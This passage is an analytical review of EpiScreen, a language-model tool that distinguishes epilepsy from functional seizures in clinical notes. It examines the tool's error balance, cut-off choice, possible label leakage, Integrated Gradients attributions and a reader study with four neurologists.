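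These percentages are calculated from the counts on the assumption that they cover only the test set, as in the preprint's tests of training-set and model size. The counts for FSLS cast some doubt on that assumption. FSLS made 573 false negatives and 360 false positives. If these were all in the test set, it misclassified 36% of the epilepsy patients and 83% of the functional-seizure patients, which is worse than chance. A tool can fail that badly at a new hospital, but the counts would be less unusual if they covered all 10,182 Minnesota patients. In that case, the Llama version would have misclassified only about 9.5% of the functional-seizure patients as having epilepsy. Either way, the Llama version made about 20 false positives for every false negative.

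### Choosing a better cut-off

A hospital could correct such a lopsided pattern without retraining the model. It would run EpiScreen on past patients with confirmed diagnoses and choose the probability cut-off that gave the balance of errors it wanted. For the Llama version, that would mean calling a patient epileptic only when the probability of epilepsy was well above 50%.

How much this would help depends on how the scores are spread out. For a rough estimate, assume that the gap between the model's two raw scores follows a bell curve in each group of patients, and that the two curves have the same width. An AUC of 0.978 then determines how far apart the curves are, which lets us calculate the number of errors at any cut-off. For the test set, the table compares the reported counts with those calculated this way at two cut-offs.

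| Cut-off | Epilepsy called functional (of 1,602) | Functional seizures called epilepsy (of 434) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 10 | 206 | 89% | 76% |
| Fewest errors in total (estimate) | about 48 | about 73 | 94% | 90% |
| Same error rate in both groups (estimate) | about 124 | about 34 | 92% | 92% |

The real scores probably don't follow bell curves, so these estimates could be some way off. Still, a higher cut-off would misclassify far fewer patients with functional seizures, but several dozen more with epilepsy. Changing the cut-off would help less in Boston, where the transferred models achieved an AUC of roughly 0.85. For that AUC, the same calculation gives a best possible accuracy of about 83%.

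The best row depends on what doctors would do with the answer. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a cut-off should be based on the harm each kind of error does, and they advise against choosing the one with the best statistical score. Maximizing balanced accuracy treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never right in medicine. In their ovarian tumor example, doctors often use a cut-off of 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each woman whose cancer they treat properly. Clinicians from different countries suggested cut-offs from 5% to 40%.

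The same reasoning gives a formula for EpiScreen. If calling epilepsy functional is r times as harmful as calling functional seizures epileptic, a doctor should treat a patient as epileptic whenever the probability of epilepsy is above

1 / (1 + r)

The cut-off is 50% when the harms are equal (r = 1) and falls to 20% when r = 4. If a doctor would stop a patient's antiseizure drugs based on EpiScreen's result, r should be high, because untreated epilepsy can kill. If the result only changes a patient's place on the waiting list for video-EEG, r could be close to 1, because a mistake delays testing by some weeks.

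By this standard, the Llama version's cut-off looks better than its balanced accuracy suggests. It classified about 238 test patients as having functional seizures, and 228 of them (96%) did. A doctor looking for people who probably don't need antiseizure drugs would get a fairly reliable list, but it would leave out almost half of the patients with functional seizures. The model missed 10 cases of epilepsy but avoided wrongly labelling 228 people as epileptic, so treating everyone as epileptic would do less harm overall only if missing a case of epilepsy were more than about 23 times as bad as the opposite mistake. The 96% would change in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

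The formula also assumes that EpiScreen's probabilities are well calibrated, which cannot be judged from its AUC and accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful. For any model that doctors might use, they recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of how the probabilities are distributed in each group, and a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs the two kinds of error. A calibration plot shows how many patients in each band of predicted probability had the condition. The simplest check of calibration is to compare the average predicted probability with the actual share of epilepsy patients, which requires no more data than the accuracy figures did.

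Yang and colleagues measured how much a model can improve when its cut-off is reset on local data. They trained models to detect COVID-19 from the records of emergency patients at four English hospital groups, then tested each model at the other three. They set the cut-offs so that the models would catch 85% of infected patients. At one of the new sites, the models caught only 67% on average, with an AUC of 0.869. When the researchers reset the cut-off on local data, the share caught rose to 79%. The AUC stayed the same because the models still ranked patients in the same order. The share caught also rose at two of the other groups, in one case from 71% to 88%, and did not change at the fourth. However, a cut-off that catches more infected patients will usually also flag more uninfected ones.

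They also trained the models further on local data, which raised the AUC at all four sites, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. For a hospital considering a ready-made model, resetting the cut-off would be the easier first step, because it needs only the model's output and some patients with a known diagnosis.

Finding those patients is harder for functional seizures than for COVID-19. To measure a specificity of about 83% to within five percentage points, a hospital would need roughly 217 patients with functional seizures, ideally confirmed by video-EEG. That is about the number in the whole Minnesota validation set, which came from 14 years of records. A small hospital would have to accept a much rougher estimate or use a cut-off from a similar hospital. It would also need to check the cut-off on patients it had not used to choose it.

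### Training data and model size

The team also tested how much EpiScreen depends on the amount of training data, the mix of diagnoses in it and the size of the base model. In each case they trained it on Boston notes and tested it on patients from both hospitals.

To test how the amount of training data affected accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 70 billion parameters on random samples of the training notes, from 5% up to the full set. The smallest sample had about 121 notes, of which about 28 described functional seizures. Trained on this sample, the model still reached an AUC of 0.806 on Boston patients and 0.924 on Minnesota patients. Scores rose substantially with more data and then leveled off, so more notes of the same kind would probably not have improved EpiScreen much.

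After fine-tuning on the small sample of 121 notes, the model scored 0.806 in Boston, which is within the range that the four base models reached without fine-tuning. It may therefore have learned very little from those notes about the harder patients. In Minnesota it scored 0.924, higher than any of the base models scored without fine-tuning. A few dozen Boston patients with functional seizures were apparently enough for the model to learn most of what separates the two groups in Minnesota.

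To test how the mix of diagnoses affects performance, the team started with equal numbers of patients with each condition, then removed patients with functional seizures until there were 5, 10, 15 or 20 epilepsy patients for every one with functional seizures. Performance was fairly stable at 5 to 1 and gradually fell beyond that. EpiScreen's own training data are below 5 to 1, at 3.3 to 1 in Boston and 3.7 to 1 in Minnesota. The fall may be due to a shortage of examples as much as to the imbalance, because at 20 to 1 the model had only a few dozen examples of functional seizures left. To separate the two, the team would have had to hold the number of functional-seizure patients fixed and add epilepsy patients. The distinction matters to a hospital that wants to train its own version, because it can easily discard surplus epilepsy records but cannot create more functional-seizure patients.

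Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At both hospitals, performance fell steadily as the models got smaller. They suggest 32 billion parameters or more as a practical compromise between accuracy and cost. In the 4-bit format they used for training, a 32-billion model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. Choosing a model of that size made little difference in Boston, where all four versions of EpiScreen scored within 0.009 of each other.

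### Why the Minnesota patients were easier

Every method, including the untrained base models and FSLS, scored higher on the Minnesota patients than on the Boston patients. This needs an explanation for the models trained on Boston notes, because models usually lose accuracy when tested at a new site.

The larger Minnesota training set explains little of the difference in AUC between the two hospitals. It has about three times as many records as the Boston set, but models trained on the Boston set scored nearly as well on Minnesota patients. Switching the training hospital changed the AUC by a few hundredths at most, apart from the weakest result in Boston, whereas switching the test hospital changed it by about a tenth. The difference must come mainly from the test patients, their notes or their labels.

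Differences between hospitals could affect EpiScreen's accuracy. *Prediction across healthcare settings*, a study of emergency departments, lists differences in case mix, patient demographics, care processes, coding practices and the use of laboratory tests. The Minnesota patients may have had more typical seizures, or their doctors may have taken fuller histories. The Minnesota notes are shorter on average than the Boston notes, so any extra information must come from what the doctors chose to write rather than from longer notes.

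Wrong labels could also explain a good part of the gap. If 10% of the Boston patients labeled as having functional seizures actually had epilepsy, even a perfect diagnostician would have an AUC of only about 0.95. With 20%, it would be about 0.90, which is close to EpiScreen's score. Boston's labels may be worse than Minnesota's because about two thirds of the period its records cover came before hospitals stopped using the less specific ICD-9 codes, compared with about one third for Minnesota. The developers' manual review should have caught many of the resulting errors, but nobody has published a count of those that remain.

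Zhou and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion from the transfer between hospitals. They argue that EpiScreen learned clinical patterns that hold in both places, such as the link between what triggers an attack and the sensations that precede it, and did not just pick up one hospital's writing habits. The results support the second claim, because a model trained in Boston can't have learned a phrase or note template that only Minnesota doctors use.

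But the notes may also contain hints of the diagnosis itself, a problem known as label leakage, and these hints could transfer just as well. Doctors in both cities would use similar words for a normal EEG during an attack or a decision to stop antiseizure drugs. A model trained in Boston could learn to rely on those words, which may be more common in the Minnesota notes. This would explain why training on 28 Boston examples of functional seizures worked so well in Minnesota, and why even FSLS scored 0.944. However, clearer symptoms among the Minnesota patients would produce the same results, so the AUCs alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. One test would be to delete every mention of test results and treatment decisions from both hospitals' notes, retrain and retest the models, and see how much of Minnesota's advantage remained.

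## Which sentences in a note drove EpiScreen's answers

EpiScreen's high scores in Minnesota could come from the way doctors there described seizures or from hints of the diagnosis itself. To investigate, Zhou and colleagues gave each sentence in a note an attribution score, which estimates how much the sentence moved the model's prediction. They scored sentences instead of single words because a feature such as tongue biting means little without context.

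### From an empty note to the real one

The scores come from Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. The method starts from an empty input, called the baseline, in which all these numbers can be zero, and moves toward the real note in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the model's output responds to a slight change in each number, and it adds up these responses over all the steps.

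If x is the real input, x′ the baseline and F the model's output, the score of the number in position i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the empty note) to 1 (the real note). The expression inside the integral is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

The gradient at the real note alone could miss sentences that drove the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Along that path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. EpiScreen could have the same problem with a note full of evidence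 for epilepsy, because once its answer is nearly certain, no single sentence changes it much.

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real note and the output for the empty one. This property, completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). It also makes the baseline important. Suppose EpiScreen gave an empty note a 75% probability of epilepsy, because most of its training patients had epilepsy, and gave the real note 95%. The sentence scores would then add up to only 20 percentage points and leave the other 75 unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline output is close to zero. The preprint's methods section does not give EpiScreen's output for an empty note.

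Zhou and colleagues had the model turn each sentence into a list of numbers, applied the method, and condensed the result into one score per sentence. They describe a high score as a large change in the prediction but do not say whether the score also reflects the direction of the change. If it does not, a sentence that counted strongly against epilepsy would rank as high as one that counted strongly for it.

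### Scores for 11 clinical categories

To see patterns across many patients, the team grouped the sentences by subject. Neurologists drew up 11 categories from earlier research:

- background, such as age and sex
- psychiatric and psychological traits
- other neurological and medical illnesses
- symptoms before a seizure
- the seizure itself
- its after-effects
- how the attacks develop over time
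- triggers
- injuries
- examination and test results
- use of health care

Llama-3.3-70B, which is also one of EpiScreen's base models, assigned each sentence to a category if one fitted. The team then took the k sentences with the highest attribution scores in each note. To score a category, they added up the attribution scores of its sentences among those k and divided by k. The table shows an invented note with k = 5.

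| Sentence | Category | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| "Her left arm jerked for about a minute." | The seizure itself | 0.30 |
| "EEG showed sharp waves on the right." | Test results | 0.25 |
| "MRI showed an old area of damage." | Test results | 0.15 |
| "She had a stroke six years ago." | Other illnesses | 0.10 |
| "She has high blood pressure." | Other illnesses | 0.05 |

Test results score (0.25 + 0.15)/5 = 0.08, the seizure itself 0.30/5 = 0.06, and other illnesses 0.15/5 = 0.03. Test results rank first even though the highest-scoring sentence describes the seizure. A category can therefore rank first because it contains many fairly influential sentences, and doctors often write at length about past illnesses and tests.

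In the Boston notes, other illnesses and test results had the highest category scores. In the Minnesota notes, background and psychiatric history were also among the highest. Descriptions of the seizures, the part of the history that neurologists try hardest to collect, did not have the highest scores at either hospital.

Some of this makes medical sense. Stroke and dementia are common causes of epilepsy in older people, and functional seizures are most common in young women. The weight on background in Minnesota suggests the model made some use of age and sex there. Psychiatric history is also informative. *The prevalence of comorbidities in people with psychogenic non-epileptic seizures (2013–2023)* examined the records of 25,858 Americans in the five years before their first recorded diagnosis of functional seizures. More than half had visits coded for mood disorders, anxiety disorders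 or epilepsy.

The published category scores cover only patients whom EpiScreen classified as having epilepsy. In that group, a high score for psychiatric history could mean that the sentences about it reported no psychiatric illness, or that they counted against epilepsy but other sentences outweighed them. Readers also can't tell from these scores what led the model to answer "functional seizures", the answer that might persuade a doctor to withhold antiseizure drugs.

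### One patient's note

The preprint also shows the highest-scoring sentences from the note of the Boston patient who had nearly ten attacks in a day. Descriptions of the attacks rank first. A neurologist would start with them too, since they cover what happened, how often and in what circumstances. Zhou and colleagues use the example to argue that EpiScreen connects related details instead of searching for one telltale phrase.

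Two EEG findings are also among the top ten sentences. Their significance depends on when the EEG was recorded. A routine EEG made before referral would be in the patient's file while they waited for video-EEG, and EpiScreen's developers intend the system to use such reports. But an EEG made during the hospital stay could come close to settling the diagnosis, because at ten attacks a day, a half-day recording would probably capture several. A model given that result would be reporting the outcome of a test it is supposed to precede.

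The example also differs from the overall Boston results, in which other illnesses and test results affected EpiScreen's answers more than descriptions of the seizures did. The two are compatible, as the invented note shows, but the example may lead readers to overestimate how much EpiScreen relies on those descriptions.

### Hints of the diagnosis in the notes

To prevent label leakage, Zhou and colleagues cut the notes off at a point before the diagnosis, using a method described in a supplement. Even a carefully cut note can contain EEG readings, a list of drugs and a doctor's suspicion, because these often exist before a final diagnosis.

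Some of this information is fair to use. A neurologist who sees a new patient also knows which drugs the patient takes and what the referring doctor suspects. But these facts reflect an earlier doctor's opinion. If a patient has taken levetiracetam, a common antiseizure drug, for five years because of a mistaken diagnosis, a model that relies on the drug list will repeat the mistake. Although it will be right about most patients, it will misclassify those who most need a second opinion.

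The 11 categories make this hard to detect because none of them covers drugs or a suspected diagnosis. A sentence such as "continues levetiracetam" might therefore be missing from the category scores. "Known seizure disorder" could count as another neurological illness, one of the leading categories at both hospitals. The category for test results also combines brain scans, routine EEGs and any surviving video-EEG findings, so its high score doesn't show which of them the model used.

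The developers removed everyone with codes for both conditions, which may have excluded many people with functional seizures whom a doctor had once diagnosed with epilepsy. If so, hints such as "history of epilepsy" would be a more reliable sign of epilepsy in the training notes than in a real clinic.

### A tool that was supposed to read the diagnosis

An older tool shows how much a model can achieve with such information. The tool, described in *Identification of patients with epilepsy using automated electronic health records phenotyping* (Fernandes, Cardall and colleagues, 2023), was designed to find people in hospital records whom doctors had already diagnosed with epilepsy. Most epilepsy studies still depend on small, hand-assembled datasets, according to *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models*, and a review, *Clinical application of artificial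 intelligence technology in epilepsy*, describes automatic identification as a way to make larger ones.

Fernandes and colleagues used 8,415 outpatient visits by 3,903 adults in a Boston hospital system. Their tool first classifies patients with both an antiseizure drug and a seizure-related diagnosis code as having epilepsy, and patients with neither as not having it. For everyone else, a statistical model weighs the codes, drugs, age, sex and 246 words and phrases from the notes. The tool reached an AUC of 1.00, with a margin of error extending down to 0.99.

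The most influential item in the statistical model was a prescription for lamotrigine, an antiseizure drug, followed by one for levetiracetam. The word "psychogenic" and phrases reporting no epileptic activity counted against epilepsy. Relying on such items is acceptable in a tool for finding known patients, which is meant to read the recorded diagnosis, but it would be a flaw in a tool for diagnosing new patients.

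EpiScreen's simple rule wrongly assigned epilepsy at 30 of 1,823 test visits. At 19 of these, a new neurologist was withdrawing a drug that an earlier neurologist had prescribed after diagnosing epilepsy. The statistical model missed epilepsy at six visits, all by patients whose notes were mostly about other problems, including depression, anxiety and pain. The researchers had excluded 736 patients because their diagnoses were uncertain, although EpiScreen is intended for such patients.

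When tested on patients from a hospital it was not trained on, EpiScreen reached a best AUC of 0.980 in Minnesota, close to that of this older tool, and 0.875 in Boston, well below it. The comparison is only rough because many of the people without epilepsy in the older study had never had anything resembling a seizure disorder, whereas all of EpiScreen's patients had one of two similar conditions, epilepsy or functional seizures, and many people with functional seizures take antiseizure drugs. Still, an AUC near 1.0 on a diagnosis that experts find difficult is a reason to check for leakage. The lower Boston scores suggest that at least some notes there lacked obvious hints.

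### What attribution scores can prove

Zhou and colleagues argue that the scores match how neurologists think. High-scoring sentences often described the seizures, their timing and test results. The model also seemed to combine groups of related details, much as an experienced doctor does when forming an overall impression. In their view, this makes it more likely that EpiScreen's predictions rest on meaningful content than on accidental patterns in the data.

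The match with doctors' judgments is weak evidence against leakage, because doctors would also find a sentence that reveals the diagnosis meaningful. For example, any neurologist would consider "no epileptic activity during a typical attack" highly relevant. Agreement with doctors can help rule out a model that relies on irrelevant details, such as the format of a date, but it can't show whether the model worked out the diagnosis or found it in the note.

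The scores may also not fully reflect what the model does. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, one for each of two sentences. If both numbers are 0 in the empty note, and they are 1 and 3 in the real note, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the first sentence a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, even though deleting the second sentence would bring the output back down to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and note that another established method, Shapley-Shubik, would give each sentence a half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

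Mathematicians have proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these proofs strengthen the case for the method but notes that each one assumes a particular type of method and a particular path from the baseline to the input.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. When people use scores from Integrated Gradients and similar methods to infer how a model would respond if part of its input changed, their inferences can be no better than random guessing. An example is inferring whether a model that detects disease on X-rays relies on a watermark in the image. Such inferences can fail because two neural networks can have identical scores but respond to the change in completely different ways. A model may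 therefore use a feature that scores zero, and increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output.

This worst-case result applies to flexible types of model, including neural networks. It rules out a guarantee that holds for all such models, but doesn't show that EpiScreen's scores are wrong. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods failed in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem also occurs in models that weren't invented for a proof.

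Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of exactly zero if the model's output does not depend on that feature at all. The high scores of the two EEG findings are therefore good evidence that those sentences affected EpiScreen's output somewhere between the empty note and the real one. A low score for a drug list or a suspected diagnosis would be weaker evidence that the model had not used it.

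### Checks for leakage

The direct way to measure leakage is to edit the notes and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs over attribution scores once researchers have a specific question. The team could compare EpiScreen's AUC on the original notes with its AUC on several edited versions.

| Edited version of the notes | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Without video-EEG results or any stated or suspected diagnosis | Does EpiScreen work without being told the answer? |
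| Also without antiseizure drugs | How much does it depend on earlier doctors' decisions? |
| Also without routine EEGs, scans and other tests | How much can it learn from the history alone? |
| Only the sentences removed from the other versions | Are the hints enough without the history? |

The team would need to retrain EpiScreen on each version of the notes. A model trained on full notes might do badly on edited ones just because they differ from its training data, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues describe for images with altered pixels. A further version, with the same number of sentences removed at random, would show how much of any drop in performance came from having less text.

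Fernandes and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the patients whom their simple rule could not classify. With diagnosis codes alone, the statistical model's balanced accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing. With drugs alone, it was 90%, and the model did better with the text of the notes than with codes, drugs, age and sex combined. The same breakdown for EpiScreen would be more informative than its category scores.

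An easier check, which needs no retraining, would be to change one sentence at a time, for example by replacing "EEG showed spikes" with "EEG was normal" or levetiracetam with a blood pressure drug, and count how often EpiScreen's answer changes. The edited notes would still read like real ones. Running this check on patients with functional seizures whom EpiScreen wrongly classified as having epilepsy could also show whether old prescriptions caused those errors.

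A sharp drop in AUC after removing phrases such as "suspected PNES" would count against EpiScreen, because it would mean the model had been relying on what a doctor already believed. A drop after removing routine EEGs would not, because a neurologist also has that evidence at referral.

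## The test with four neurologists and 300 cases

Zhou and colleagues gave four neurologists the notes of 300 Boston patients, along with EpiScreen's answers and sentence attribution scores, and compared their diagnoses with those they made unaided. The two residents, who were still training in neurology, classified 79.3% of the patients correctly on their own and 88.0% with EpiScreen. The two senior neurologists went from 81.7% to 89.3%. EpiScreen alone scored 81.0%, so each pair did better with the system than the pair or the system did alone.

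### How the test worked

The team drew the 300 cases at random from the Boston test set and kept the original mix of diagnoses, about 230 patients with epilepsy and 70 with functional seizures. The four neurologists were two residents and two seniors, both with more than ten years of experience. Each pair had to agree on an answer, so the test produced one set of diagnoses from the residents and one from the seniors. All four could look things up on the internet, as they would at work.

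For each aided case, the neurologists saw EpiScreen's diagnosis and how strongly each sentence of the note had influenced it. Zhou and colleagues expected this highlighting to keep busy doctors from overlooking relevant details scattered through a long note. They also expected that doctors who saw the grounds for a diagnosis could question it instead of accepting it blindly.

The methods section doesn't specify which version of EpiScreen was used, but it was apparently one trained on Boston notes. It misclassified 57 of the 300 patients, an accuracy of 81%, while the versions trained in Minnesota classified only 70.0% to 77.0% of Boston patients correctly. The neurologists therefore had better advice than a new hospital might get. At the accuracy of the Minnesota versions, EpiScreen would have misclassified 69 to 90 of the 300 patients.

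### The size of the improvement

The intervals in this table come from a standard formula for percentages and reflect only the chance involved in drawing 300 patients.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (of 300) | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 238 | 79.3% | 75%–84% |
| Residents with EpiScreen | 264 | 88.0% | 84%–92% |
| Seniors alone | 245 | 81.7% | 77%–86% |
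| Seniors with EpiScreen | 268 | 89.3% | 86%–93% |
| EpiScreen alone | 243 | 81.0% | 77%–85% |
| Always "epilepsy" | 230 | 76.7% | – |

The preprint's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 10.9%". This is the residents' relative gain, from 238 correct answers to 264. In percentage points, the residents gained 8.7 (26 patients in 300) and the senior neurologists gained 7.7 (23 patients). Because the abstract also compares the aided neurologists with "unaided experts", readers could mistake the 10.9% for the senior neurologists' gain.

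To check whether chance could explain the gains, Zhou and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for two unrelated groups. But the same doctors judged the same patients with and without help, so a paired test such as McNemar's would have suited the data better. McNemar's test uses only the patients whose classification changed, and compares corrections with new mistakes.

The published totals don't give those two numbers, but they limit what they could be. The residents' errors fell from 62 to 36. They may have corrected 26 answers and spoiled none or, in the least favorable case, corrected all 62 and made 36 new mistakes. Even then, a gain this large would occur only about 1% of the time if help made no difference. For the seniors, the figure in the least favorable case is also between 1% and 2%. The conclusion that both pairs did better on the aided readings therefore still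 holds despite the unsuitable test, but it is harder to establish why they did better.

### Which patients the neurologists got wrong

According to the preprint, the residents' false negatives (epilepsy called functional) fell from 36 to 14, and the seniors' false positives (functional seizures called epilepsy) fell from 37 to 19. The other counts can be calculated from the accuracies. For example, the unaided residents made 62 errors, of which 36 were false negatives, so the other 26 were false positives.

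| Who made the diagnosis | Epilepsy called functional (of 230) | Functional seizures called epilepsy (of 70) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 36 | 26 | 74% |
| Residents with EpiScreen | 14 | 22 | 81% |
| Seniors alone | 18 | 37 | 70% |
| Seniors with EpiScreen | 13 | 19 | 84% |

Each pair improved mainly where it had been weak. The residents had missed many cases of epilepsy, and with EpiScreen they missed far fewer. Their false positives fell by only four, which could easily be chance. The seniors had missed little epilepsy, and their drop from 18 missed cases to 13 could also be chance. But they stopped mislabeling about a quarter of the patients with functional seizures.

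Without assistance, the senior neurologists misdiagnosed slightly more than half of the patients with functional seizures as having epilepsy, so they did worse than chance in that group. The residents had higher balanced accuracy.

That ranking probably reflects caution more than skill. The seniors answered "epilepsy" for 249 patients and the residents for 220, when the true number was about 230. If doctors' impressions follow the same bell curves used earlier to estimate EpiScreen's errors at different cut-offs, the two pairs were equally good at telling the conditions apart, with an AUC of about 0.83, but the seniors needed less evidence to say "epilepsy". Having seen the consequences of untreated epilepsy might make doctors more cautious in this way. The seniors' errors would also have done less harm overall than the residents' if calling epilepsy functional was at least about 0.6 times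 as bad as the opposite mistake. Most neurologists would consider it worse than the opposite mistake.

EpiScreen improved the neurologists' ability to tell the two conditions apart, as well as making the residents more cautious and the seniors less so. On the same assumption, a reader with an AUC of 0.83 can classify at most about 82% of these patients correctly at any cut-off, and the seniors were already at that limit. The aided results correspond to an AUC of about 0.92 for the residents and 0.94 for the seniors. EpiScreen's own AUC on Boston patients was lower. The neurologists' lead over the system was partly due to its poor cut-off, since a better one could have raised its accuracy from 81% to about 85%.

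If the neurologists read the same shortened notes as EpiScreen, their unaided results indicate that few of those notes stated the diagnosis outright, because four neurologists are unlikely to have missed it in a fifth of the cases. The notes may still have contained subtler hints. Zhou and colleagues did not run the test on Minnesota notes, where leakage is a more serious concern because EpiScreen's scores were nearly perfect.

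### Other reasons the scores might have risen

The methods section doesn't mention an interval between the unaided and aided readings, or a random order. If the neurologists first judged a patient alone and then saw the same note with EpiScreen's answer, they had the benefit of a second reading as well as EpiScreen's help. People notice things on a second reading, particularly in a note of more than a thousand words. Having the neurologists reread some of the notes without EpiScreen would have shown how much rereading alone helped.

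*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used a crossover design to deal with the problem. The study randomly assigned pathologists to two groups. One group worked with AI help first and the other without it, and then they switched. If practice or familiarity improves everyone's second round, it raises the scores with and without help about equally.

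The reference diagnoses could also have made EpiScreen look more useful than it is. Boston doctors' diagnoses were used both to train EpiScreen and to score the test. If a senior neurologist rightly concluded from a note that a patient had functional seizures, but the hospital had recorded epilepsy, EpiScreen might also answer "epilepsy" because it had learned from similar records. If the neurologist then switched to EpiScreen's answer, the test would count the switch as a corrected error. Nobody knows how often this happened, and only cases confirmed by video-EEG could show it.

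Two pairs of doctors is also a very small sample. The 300 patients make the figures fairly precise for these four people, but another two residents might have gained three points or fifteen. The test also can't establish whether experience changes the benefit, because there were so few doctors and the difference between the pairs was only three patients. Each pair answered jointly, so one confident member may have decided most of the cases. Recording each person's answer before the discussion would have given four sets of answers instead of two, without recruiting more doctors.

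Studies with more readers can separate the effect of AI help from the differences between doctors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopedic doctors diagnose the same 40 cases before and after seeing a language model's suggestions, for a total of 3,360 answers. The researchers used a statistical model that accounted for differences in the doctors' skill and the cases' difficulty. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. That study had no unaided second reading either, but its result doesn't depend on two pairs of doctors. Kerr and colleagues recruited 163 clinicians for their test of FSLS.

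The setting was also artificial, because the four neurologists had only another doctor's notes and could not question the patient or a witness. Their unaided scores were therefore probably lower than they would be if they saw the patients in person, which left EpiScreen more room to help.

Finally, the neurologists received EpiScreen's answer and the sentence scores together, so the test can't separate their benefits. The highlighted sentences may have drawn the neurologists' attention to details they had missed, or the neurologists may have ignored the highlighting and changed their minds because of the answer. A hospital would want to know which, because calculating the sentence scores takes far more computing than producing the answer alone.

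### Why two imperfect readers can do better together

Doctors who are right about 80% of the time can reach almost 90% with advice from a system that is right 81% of the time, if the doctors and the system make different mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and a model each classify 80 of 100 patients correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20, they never disagree, and the doctor learns nothing from the model. If their errors are unrelated, both are right about 64 patients, both are wrong about 4, and they disagree about the other 32. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time they disagree.

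The disagreements help only if the doctor can tell which answer is right. A doctor who chose at random would get 16 of the 32 right on average, for a total of 80 correct answers, the same as before. One who chose correctly three times out of four would get 24 right and reach 88, and one who always chose correctly would reach 96.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often the neurologists in Boston settled disagreements with EpiScreen correctly. If EpiScreen's 57 errors were unrelated to the residents' 62, both would have been wrong about roughly 12 patients and right about 193, and they would have disagreed about 95. If the residents also kept their answer whenever EpiScreen agreed with it, they had to settle about 71 of the 95 disagreements correctly, or 75%, to reach 264 correct answers. The same calculation gives 76% for the seniors.

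The errors probably overlapped more than this, because a vague or misleading note would make both a neurologist and a language model more likely to be wrong. If the residents and EpiScreen had both been wrong about 30 patients, they would have disagreed about only 59, and the residents would have had to settle 90% of those disagreements correctly. That seems a high rate for doctors choosing between their own first impression and a system of similar accuracy. Either the errors overlapped little, or part of the improvement came from something else, such as the second reading. Zhou and colleagues could check this with their existing data by counting, for each unaided pair, the patients that both the pair and EpiScreen got wrong.

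Computers and neurologists appear to make different mistakes on this diagnosis. UCLA Health's *Getting help for non-epileptic seizures* describes a study of an earlier form of FSLS in 1,616 patients, of whom 361 had functional seizures confirmed by video-EEG. The score identified 84% of these, about the same share as neurologists did, but the two missed different people, and only 3% of patients were missed by both. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been expected to miss 16% of 16%, or 2.6%.

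That score probably differed more from the neurologists than EpiScreen did from the doctors in its test. The score applies fixed weights to a list of clinical facts, whereas neurologists form an overall impression. EpiScreen was given the same text as the doctors, and its developers argue that it also forms something like an overall impression. A model that imitates expert reasoning more closely is likely to share more of the experts' mistakes.

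### Trials of doctors working with language models

A review of 52 clinical studies, summarized in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve doctors' performance, but that a doctor working with AI rarely outperforms both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Results outside medicine are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. In the EpiScreen test, the neurologists and the AI performed about equally well on their own.

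Randomized trials with large language models have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

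Later trials found more benefit. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a second trial by Goh and colleagues in 2025 found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* and EpiScreen's developers both cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. Wang and colleagues also saw signs of publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may not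 have been published.

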